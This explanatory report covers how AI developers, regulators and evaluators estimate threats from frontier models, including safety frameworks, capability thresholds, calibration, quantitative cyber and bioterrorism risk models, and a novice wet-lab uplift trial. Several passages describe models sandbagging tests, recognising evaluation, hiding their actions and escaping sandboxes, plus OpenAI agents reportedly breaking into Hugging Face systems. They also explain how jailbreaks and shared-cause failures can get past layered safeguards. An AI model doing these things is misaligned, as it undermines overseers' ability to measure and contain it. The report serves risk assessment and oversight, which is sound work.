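# How regulators, auditors and developers estimate the threat from AI systems, and how accurate their estimates are

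## What a threat estimate for an AI system contains

A threat estimate for an AI system is a judgement of how likely the system is to cause or enable a given harm, after allowing for the safeguards around it. Most estimates concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The harms are large, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a model's help, a wave of cyberattacks, or a model that its developer can no longer control. Most of these harms have never happened on the scale people fear, so people have to estimate the threat before they have experience of it.

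In 2023, developers began to set out in writing how they would make such estimates. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released its first Responsible Scaling Policy that year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a document, known in the field as a safety framework.

### The overseers and their decisions

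An overseer is anyone charged with judging an AI system's danger, and there are four main kinds. A developer's own safety team has the most decisions to make. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and recommends releasing a model, testing it further, or adding safeguards first. Senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A developer can also restrict a model to chosen customers, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with a hacking model described in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It can also delay training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November 2026 to January.

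State institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models, often before release, and pass on what they find. Their role is mainly to advise. Independent evaluators examine models or a developer's internal practices, and decide what to publish and how firmly to word it. METR and Apollo Research are two of the best known. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with both, and with two other organisations, for them to work inside the company as embedded assessors with access to internal material, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

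California's SB-53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that regulators also be able to block releases and training runs, according to Mathur.

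These decisions need different amounts of certainty. A safety team needs only a plausible danger to consider adding a filter, while a regulator needs something close to proof to fine a company. Business Standard noted in November 2026 that much of the testing everyone depends on still happens inside the companies.

### The parts of an estimate

Safety engineers in older industries express risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Developers of frontier models rely mainly on capability tests, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these tests show what a model can do and do not measure risk. A threat estimate has to combine capability with four other factors: the model's propensity (what it tends to do unprompted), the number and skill of the people who would misuse it, the strength of the safeguards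 and containment, and the size of the harm.

To assess capability, OpenAI asks whether a model could enable a person with only a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the same person using the tools available in 2021. The improvement over what the person could do without the model is called uplift. A model that recites a textbook has plenty of knowledge but provides little uplift. OpenAI's tests cover the whole process from idea to release of the agent, including laboratory troubleshooting. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best software tools they have, because a determined person would look for the same advantages. This effort to draw out a model's abilities is called elicitation. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better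 method.

Propensity matters little in this case because the novice already intends harm. The threat depends on how many such people there are and how much they can do in a laboratory. Testing the model cannot measure either, so the overseer has to draw on intelligence work, criminal history or the opinion of biologists.

A threat estimate also covers safeguards and the size of the possible harm. OpenAI says a developer might argue that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks (tricks that get round a refusal), that monitoring catches the user before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

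An example with invented figures shows how the parts combine. Suppose 200 people a year would attempt an attack, and the safeguards stop 95% of them, so ten get the model's help. If that help raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the model adds about 0.009 attacks a year, or one every 110 years. If the safeguards stop only half, 100 people get help and the model adds about one attack every 11 years, even though the capability test result would be the same in both cases.

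### When the model is the adversary

The estimate needs different inputs if the danger comes from the model itself, such as a coding agent that works inside the company and pursues an aim its developer never intended. The estimate no longer includes the number of criminals. The model's propensity, which hardly mattered for the novice, becomes central, as do the agent's permissions. The estimate also has to cover whether the model can carry out a long plan without human direction and whether it can hide what it is doing.

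The safeguards against such a model are partly technical limits on what it can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off computing environment) is not enough by itself for highly capable models. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's propensities, and relies more on the model's good behaviour once the model has wider access.

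A further difficulty, which seems to be the deepest, is that some capabilities can weaken the safeguards meant to contain them. A model that is better at hacking may well be better at getting out of its sandbox, whereas a model that is better at biology does not thereby weaken the filter between it and a novice. OpenAI recognises that a model with strong hacking skills that can also act alone for long periods could bypass sandboxes and monitors, and that the company might then lose track of every other risk. Such a model might also interfere with the measurement by recognising that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). OpenAI's remedy for sandbagging is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

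Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an estimate of this sort. Anthropic judges it unlikely that its models have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely that they have a severe and pervasive misalignment (a conflict between the model's aims and its developer's) that nobody has noticed. If they did have such a misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The reassurance therefore comes mostly from judgements about what the models can and would do, and rather little from the safeguards.

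### Capability thresholds

A full threat estimate is hard to make, and developers mostly use a substitute called a capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which a developer's framework, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. If a measure of danger reaches a set level, a matching measure of protection must reach its own set level. Stelling and colleagues hold that the developer should use a risk model to show why that pairing keeps the remaining danger tolerable.

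OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model reaches High when it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it could open a route with no precedent. This version dates from April 2025. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. The company was still issuing ratings on the same scale that November.

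| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
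| AI self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

For biology and cybersecurity, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated Critical needs them during development as well, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified which safeguards are required.

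The procedure starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed it, or ask for a deeper study, for instance with outside experts or laboratory trials. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score alone does not decide the outcome. If the group concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it reviews a second report on how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

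This arrangement lets developers fix a threshold before they have the model and test for it without guessing how many terrorists there are. But the estimate still has gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because the definitions use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice requires to allow for weak tests or for abilities that improve after the assessment. Whether a model has crossed a threshold can also be a matter of opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

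### Calibration, and why it is hard to check

The standard way to judge forecasters, and so a natural way to judge people who estimate threats, is to check their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, of all the events they give a 20% chance, about one in five happens.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of a forecaster's probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If three of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 10% every time has three squares of 0.81 and seven of 0.01, which average 0.25. One who said 30% every time has three squares of 0.49 and seven of 0.09, which average 0.21. A forecaster who said 50% every time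 would also score 0.25, the same as the one who said 10%.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events will occur. The forecaster who said 30% was calibrated but had no idea which three events would occur. Someone who gave 90% to those three and 10% to the rest would score 0.01.

Threat estimates are hard to score this way, most obviously because the harms are rare. If one overseer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, their Brier scores after ten years without a catastrophe differ by about one millionth. If a catastrophe does happen in one of those years, both score almost exactly 0.1. The scores are nearly the same in either case, although the estimates differ by a factor of 100. Ten years without a catastrophe also wouldn't refute the higher estimate, which implies about a 99% chance of that outcome.

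Many estimates contain no number. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice accepts a rating such as "moderate", or "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, and Anthropic also states its judgements about its own models in words. If a harm rated "unlikely" occurs, the overseer can still defend the rating, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Thresholds also change. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May, so an estimate made in March and an outcome seen in June may concern different questions.

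A warning that leads to an effective safeguard is hard to check, because the safeguard prevents the event that would have tested the warning. Suppose an overseer warns that a model would help novices make pathogens, the developer installs a filter, and no attack follows. The filter may have worked, but it may also be that the model was never much help or that nobody tried. The outcome is the same in each case, so a good warning looks just like a false alarm.

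### Four ways to be wrong

The total threat estimate is very hard to score, so it makes sense to look for errors in its parts. People can test two of them, capability and safeguards, and estimates of these two can be wrong in four ways.

An overseer can judge capability too low, usually because of weak elicitation. Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, though it thought the effect was probably small. If the model is the adversary, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) would produce the same error. An overseer can also judge capability too high if the test questions were in the training data, because the model may recognise them and score well without the skill. Anthropic raised this problem in a paper covered by Business Standard.

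Testers overestimate safeguards when the test is easier to withstand than a real attack. According to the same paper, a model may refuse a request at first but comply after several follow-up questions, and an AI grader may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. Testers can easily underestimate safeguards when they attack only one layer. They would count a jailbreak that gets past the refusal training as a failure of the safeguards, even if monitoring would have caught the user within the hour.

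Underrating the model or overrating its safeguards puts a dangerous system into use with too little protection. The reverse errors can lead to restrictions that block useful work. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Restricting such a model also keeps it from people who would repair flaws of that kind. An overseer who overrates both the model and its filter may get the total threat roughly right because the two errors cancel, but will then be badly wrong about the next model released with the same filter.

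## Theory: from test results to a probability of harm

Capability tests do not measure risk. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, its developer still has to estimate how much more likely a damaging attack becomes once criminals have the model. That estimate requires judging what the model can really do, and then what people would do with it.

### What a test score proves

A test result is a lower bound on a model's capability. A model that completes a task in a test can do the task, but one that fails may later succeed for somebody who writes a better prompt, gives it the right tools or lets it run longer.

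Chance makes failures even harder to interpret. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in twenty will fail twenty attempts in a row about 36% of the time, so testers could easily conclude that it can't solve the problem. A hacker who can retry a hundred times would almost certainly get a solution. The definition of success also matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. A model that succeeds half the time would miss that threshold but still be very useful to a criminal.

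Many researchers conclude that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case. The worst a model can do must be at least as bad as the worst its testers have found, and it may be much worse. Better elicitation narrows the gap, but testers can't try everything, and they can only find out how much it raises scores by measuring.

That logic covers only the task in the test, which is rarely a whole crime, so a high score can overstate the danger. A hacking exercise has a solution that its designers built in, and no security team is watching. A person who can make a virus in a supervised trial, with the equipment provided, may fail at home, where they also have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials and avoid the police.

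Both arguments can be right. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success in the laboratory from 1% to 11%, and the rest of the plan works 1% of the time. The chance that the whole plan succeeds rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. An overseer who took the 11% for the chance of an attack would be wrong by a factor of 100. But the threat has grown elevenfold, or more if the model also helps with the other steps. A test of one step can therefore give a good estimate of how much a model multiplies a threat without showing how large the threat is.

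### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

A quantitative risk model tries to fill in the missing steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by a state. In each case the adversary is a person or group with full use of an AI model and no working safeguards in the way. The expected damage in a year is a product of four quantities:

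*number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving from one machine to another, and taking data out. They picked the tactics each kind of attack needs and treated them as steps. An attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, given that the earlier steps worked. With five steps at 80% each, an attack succeeds 33% of the time. If an AI model raises every step to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time, so modest help with each step nearly doubles the chance of success.

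The team then needed a baseline, meaning the damage to expect if attackers got no real help from AI. They took it from government and police figures, security companies' data and press reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. An expert checked each model. In a small test of this checking, described in their paper on method, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

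To link the baseline to test scores, the team chose two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to detect, exploit or repair. The team took five tasks of increasing difficulty from each, then asked experts questions such as "If this were the hardest task an AI model could do, how likely would a criminal group with that model be to get into the network?" One scenario had ten inputs, which made 50 questions for each expert.

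The experts answered in a Delphi study, a procedure in which people estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A computer then drew values at random from one expert's ranges and multiplied them together, repeating this many times across all nine experts to produce a range of possible damage.

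This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. To cover all nine, Murray and colleagues prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, these simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated one, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

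The human answers had problems too. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well should give wider ranges when their guesses are far from the group's. The correlation between range width and distance from the group's guesses averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. In one case an expert put an input at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

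With the best models of October 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of such skilled attackers. But part of the fall occurred because the baseline ranges had long upper tails and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges, which lowered the average. If a loss is usually $1 million but has a 5% chance of being $100 million, the average is about $6 million. Without the rare case, the average drops to $1 million, although the usual loss is the same.

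The largest rise was in amateur phishing, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a persuasive email. The simulated experts had to infer that ability from hacking tasks.

In these models, the benchmark scores are measured and the baseline is partly measured, but experts, or a language model imitating them, estimate the link between the two. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The lower-bound problem also applies to these models. All nine rely on the same benchmarks, so weak elicitation would lower every estimate at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of weak elicitation, if included in the models, would matter more than any other input.

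### From a laboratory trial to an epidemic

Cybercrime leaves records, but no lone terrorist has ever started an epidemic with an engineered virus, so the same exercise is much harder for biology. Righetti (2025) attempted it for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The paper considers attacks by an individual or a group of up to five people, with no state or terrorist organisation directing them, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people.

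Righetti starts from a hypothetical randomised trial in which access to an AI system raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can make an influenza virus. The system also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts finds satisfactory. Righetti asks how much such a system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic if developers added no further safeguards.

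The model multiplies six inputs, with separate values for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a science or engineering degree, and everybody else who could afford the equipment. Righetti also rates the evidence for each input.

| Input | Without the AI system | With it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 biology PhDs; 20 million science graduates; 200 million others | Same | High |
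| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Low |
| Chance of getting past obstacles outside the laboratory | Between a third and two thirds | Same | Medium |
| Number per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Low |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Same | High |

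The first five inputs give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths. Righetti's estimate rises from 0.15% a year to 1.0%, or from about one epidemic in 670 years to one in 100. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and then gave their own estimates, and their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they hadn't read Righetti's analysis first. The ranges are also very wide. Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% figure is 0.15% to 13%.

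Most of the increase comes from people without a doctorate. Among science graduates, the share who could make the virus rises elevenfold. Righetti also assumes that they become twice as likely to try, so their contribution to the threat rises 22-fold, while the biology PhDs' contribution only doubles. With the central values above, the final probability would be a little over half as high if nobody became more likely to try. A laboratory trial could test the elevenfold rise, but not whether twice as many people would try to start an epidemic.

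Even the well-supported inputs involve some guessing. To count biology PhDs, Righetti took the roughly 2,600 who graduate each year in the United States, multiplied by 16 for the number of year groups with relevant skills, assumed that 60% have enough money, and multiplied by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000, which Righetti rounded to 100,000 and then raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources. The graduation figures are official statistics, but the other three numbers are judgements. An error of 50% in this input hardly matters, because the uncertainty about how many people would try is much larger.

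The laboratory figures also depend on a guess about how long people would keep trying, because those who persist are more likely to succeed. Righetti looked at how long past terrorists had spent on their plans, asked experts and forecasters, and checked the answers against studies of dieting, gym membership and New Year's resolutions. Righetti concluded that about a third of those who put in a month's work would still be going after three months, and 8% after a year. An AI system that helps only people who would work for a year adds little to the threat, because few attackers would last that long.

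### When a safeguard is worth its cost

An overseer with an estimate like 0.6% still has to decide what to do about it. A simple rule from decision theory helps. Suppose a safeguard costs C a year and would prevent a loss L, and the loss would otherwise happen in a given year with probability p. Without the safeguard the expected loss is p × L. With it, the overseer pays C for certain. The safeguard is worth adding when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

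*p > C/L*

If the safeguard costs $20 million a year and the loss would be $10 billion, the threshold is 0.2%. An overseer who puts the probability at 0.1% expects to lose $10 million a year without the safeguard, and so decides not to buy it. If the true probability is 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 million a year, and an error of 0.4 percentage points has led to a decision that wastes $30 million a year on average.

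The opposite mistake, overestimating the probability, costs less. If the overseer believes it is 0.5% when it is really 0.1%, they spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million, a net waste of $10 million. An overseer who adds a needless safeguard wastes at most its cost, C, which can be far less than the loss from leaving out a necessary one. This favors caution, but only if C includes all the costs, such as the useful research that the safeguard blocks. An error doesn't change the decision if the estimate and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold. An overseer who says 2% when the truth is 10% still buys the safeguard.

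Real safeguards rarely prevent the whole loss. One that works half the time has half the benefit, so the threshold doubles to 0.4%.

The rule also explains why an overseer may act on a danger that they "cannot rule out" without believing it likely. With a threshold of 0.2%, someone who is 99% sure that nothing will happen this year should still pay for the safeguard, because the remaining 1% is five times the threshold. The same can hold for someone who is unsure of the probability itself. Suppose they think the yearly probability is most likely 0.01%, but see a one in ten chance that it is 5%. The average is about 0.5%, so they should buy the safeguard even though they think the low figure is probably right. For the same reason, an overseer who applies the rule to Righetti's estimates should use the average rather than the median, which is considerably lower because the ranges are so lopsided.

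Several developers have said that they could not rule out dangerous biological or cyber capabilities in their models, and have added safeguards as a result. But an overseer could say the same of almost any model, because a model's failure on tests never completely rules out a capability. Being unable to rule out a capability justifies a safeguard only if the overseer also thinks that the probability is above C/L, which requires at least a rough estimate of that probability.

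For the largest harms, a rough estimate may be enough. Righetti values 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $20 trillion, and a $20 million safeguard that reliably prevented it would be worth buying if the yearly probability of the epidemic were one in a million. Righetti's estimate of the increase could be a thousand times too high and the safeguard would still be worth buying. In such a case, it is harder to determine whether the safeguard works and what it costs.

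### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually rely on several layers of safeguards, such as refusals, a filter and a monitor. If each of these three layers misses 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent, then 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. All three layers may depend on recognising the same kinds of wording, in which case a user who writes in an unfamiliar code could get past all of them. If the adversary is the model itself, it might gain control of the computer that runs all the safeguards. Suppose a shared cause like these defeats all three layers in 5% of attacks. For each layer's overall miss rate to stay at 10%, it must independently miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. All three layers will rarely miss the same one of these, so the combined miss rate is about 5%, which is 50 times the 0.1% expected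 under independence.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each layer misses 10% in both cases. Testers have to attack the whole system and think of the shared cause. If none of them tries an unfamiliar code, they may report a figure close to 0.1% in good faith.

An error like this can easily reverse a decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cause the $10 billion loss if nothing stopped it. If the layers are independent, the chance of such an attack getting through is 0.01% a year, far below the 0.2% threshold, so a further $20 million safeguard is not worth buying. With the shared cause, the chance is 0.5% a year, and the safeguard is worth buying if it works differently from the existing layers, for example by checking who the users are.

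Assuming independence also distorts estimates of an attacker's chance of success. Murray and colleagues ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, which partly accounts for dependence between steps. But if an attacker can get in by either of two routes, they treat the routes as independent. With a 30% chance for each, the attacker gets in 51% of the time. If the same skill decides both, an attacker who fails at one will fail at the other, and the figure may be as low as 30%. The assumption can therefore overstate an attacker's chance of success when only one of several routes is needed, although it overstates the strength of safeguards when an attack has to get past them all.

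They also leave out the possibility that a higher chance of success would attract more attackers.

The experts Righetti interviewed did not think any single technical barrier blocks every attempt at bioterrorism. Many compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If that comparison is right, an AI system that weakens several barriers at once is much more dangerous than one that removes a single barrier, and testing one skill at a time could miss that danger.

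### What the models leave out

A risk model can only include harms that its makers have thought of. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method in cybercrime and modelled nine of them, mainly kinds of attack that have been common in the past. Experts suggested to the team that AI might lead to something quite new, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program, but none of the nine scenarios is of this kind. The team argues that new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total over the next 12 months. That may be right, but it is not a reason to expect the same five years from now.

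A model can also miss risks within the scenario it covers. Engineering risk models often include an allowance for routes to failure that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set this allowance to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Righetti models only lone attackers who use viruses that spread from person to person, which leaves out states, larger groups and anthrax. Righetti therefore suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system of that ability.

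Some of the inputs can be checked. One of the ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI systems can do everything in BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security companies to see. Its cause would be hard to identify, though, because AI systems and criminal habits are both changing quickly. Murray and colleagues also hope to predict the results of uplift trials. For now they mostly compare one set of estimates with another, and they point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

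Other inputs may never be checkable. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and came to vastly different conclusions. The same could easily happen with estimates of how often people try to start epidemics. Righetti's central value implies that among 20 million science graduates, about 0.6 a year would make an attempt. Somebody else might reasonably say 0.06, which would make the estimated threat from science graduates ten times smaller. Most people who tried would give up or fail within months, probably without anyone noticing, so counting known attempts could not show which figure is right. Intelligence agencies may have better data, but they do not publish it.

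## Controlled experiments: human trials and blind tests of auditors

Experiments can replace some of the guesses in a risk model with measurements. For example, Righetti rated the evidence on how many people could make a virus in a laboratory as low. A trial can test this directly by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet. The adversary in this section's biology experiments is a person with little training who misuses a model, while in the test of auditors it is the model itself.

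### A written exam in virology

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and about three dozen leading virologists who each took parts of it averaged 22%. The latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help. Not all scores cover the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full test at 279 questions and leaves out the 172 that need images.

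The experts' average of 22% is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Someone with a 75% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, would get a five-statement question right 24% of the time. With a 90% chance per statement, they would get it right 59% of the time. The gap between the virologists and the latest models may therefore reflect a fairly modest difference in accuracy on individual statements.

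The models overtook the experts in early 2025. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Until then, developers could cite scores below the experts' as a reason to think the danger was small. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. An expert wrote each question and included the relevant details, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and recognise a bad answer.

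### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit also based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether models that do well on such exams help novices do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Between June and August 2025 they could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

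Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 people could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everybody had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants received only a goal for each task and had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

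Three core tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The virus used cannot multiply by itself and is easier to make than influenza. Hong and colleagues had registered in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task.

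| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. This surprised most forecasters, whose median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete them, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

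The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, but this did not lead more people to finish.

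### What nine successes can exclude

There were nine successes in total, so one or two people could change the result. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group, the AI group would have been ahead by 6.5% to 5.3%. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making a novice anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish to about two and a half times as likely.

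The trial gives firmer evidence about the success rates. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which by a standard calculation puts the true rate for people like them between about 2% and 13%. That rules out the 40% that Hong and colleagues assumed when they decided how many people to recruit. The same kind of calculation rules out an increase from AI help of more than about 7 percentage points. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed an increase of 10 points in the model that put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1%. The AI models of mid-2025 apparently did not help that much, even with an easier virus.

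A doubling, say from 4% to 8%, remains possible and would double the threat from that group. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed. Because so few participants succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The model's estimate for completing all three core tasks is only 1.32, whereas a gain of 1.42 on each task would compound to almost 2.9. The 1.42 is a prediction for a new task, and one of the three core tasks, assembling DNA, showed no gain.

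Hong and colleagues did this analysis after the main result was known, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. However, they compared several versions of the model, and the combined estimates were broadly similar. The best reading of the trial is probably that there was a modest benefit, though there may have been none.

### Why the novices failed

The obvious explanation is that biology needs skills people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models found their opinion of them fell, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

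A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), complicates this explanation. It examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which starts with choosing fragments and a method, a step people can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of the group succeeded at the whole task, so most of the 56 appeared to have failed during the laboratory work.

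But many had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had both the right fragments and the right method. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The researchers attribute part of the failure to incorrect advice from the models.

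If the models had given all 60 people who requested materials the right answer, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, much of the barrier in this task may have come from the models' mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of them.

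So the trial may be weak evidence about current models. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote of such trials as yet to come. Forecasters who knew the 2025 result expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial's eight weeks of laboratory work alone.

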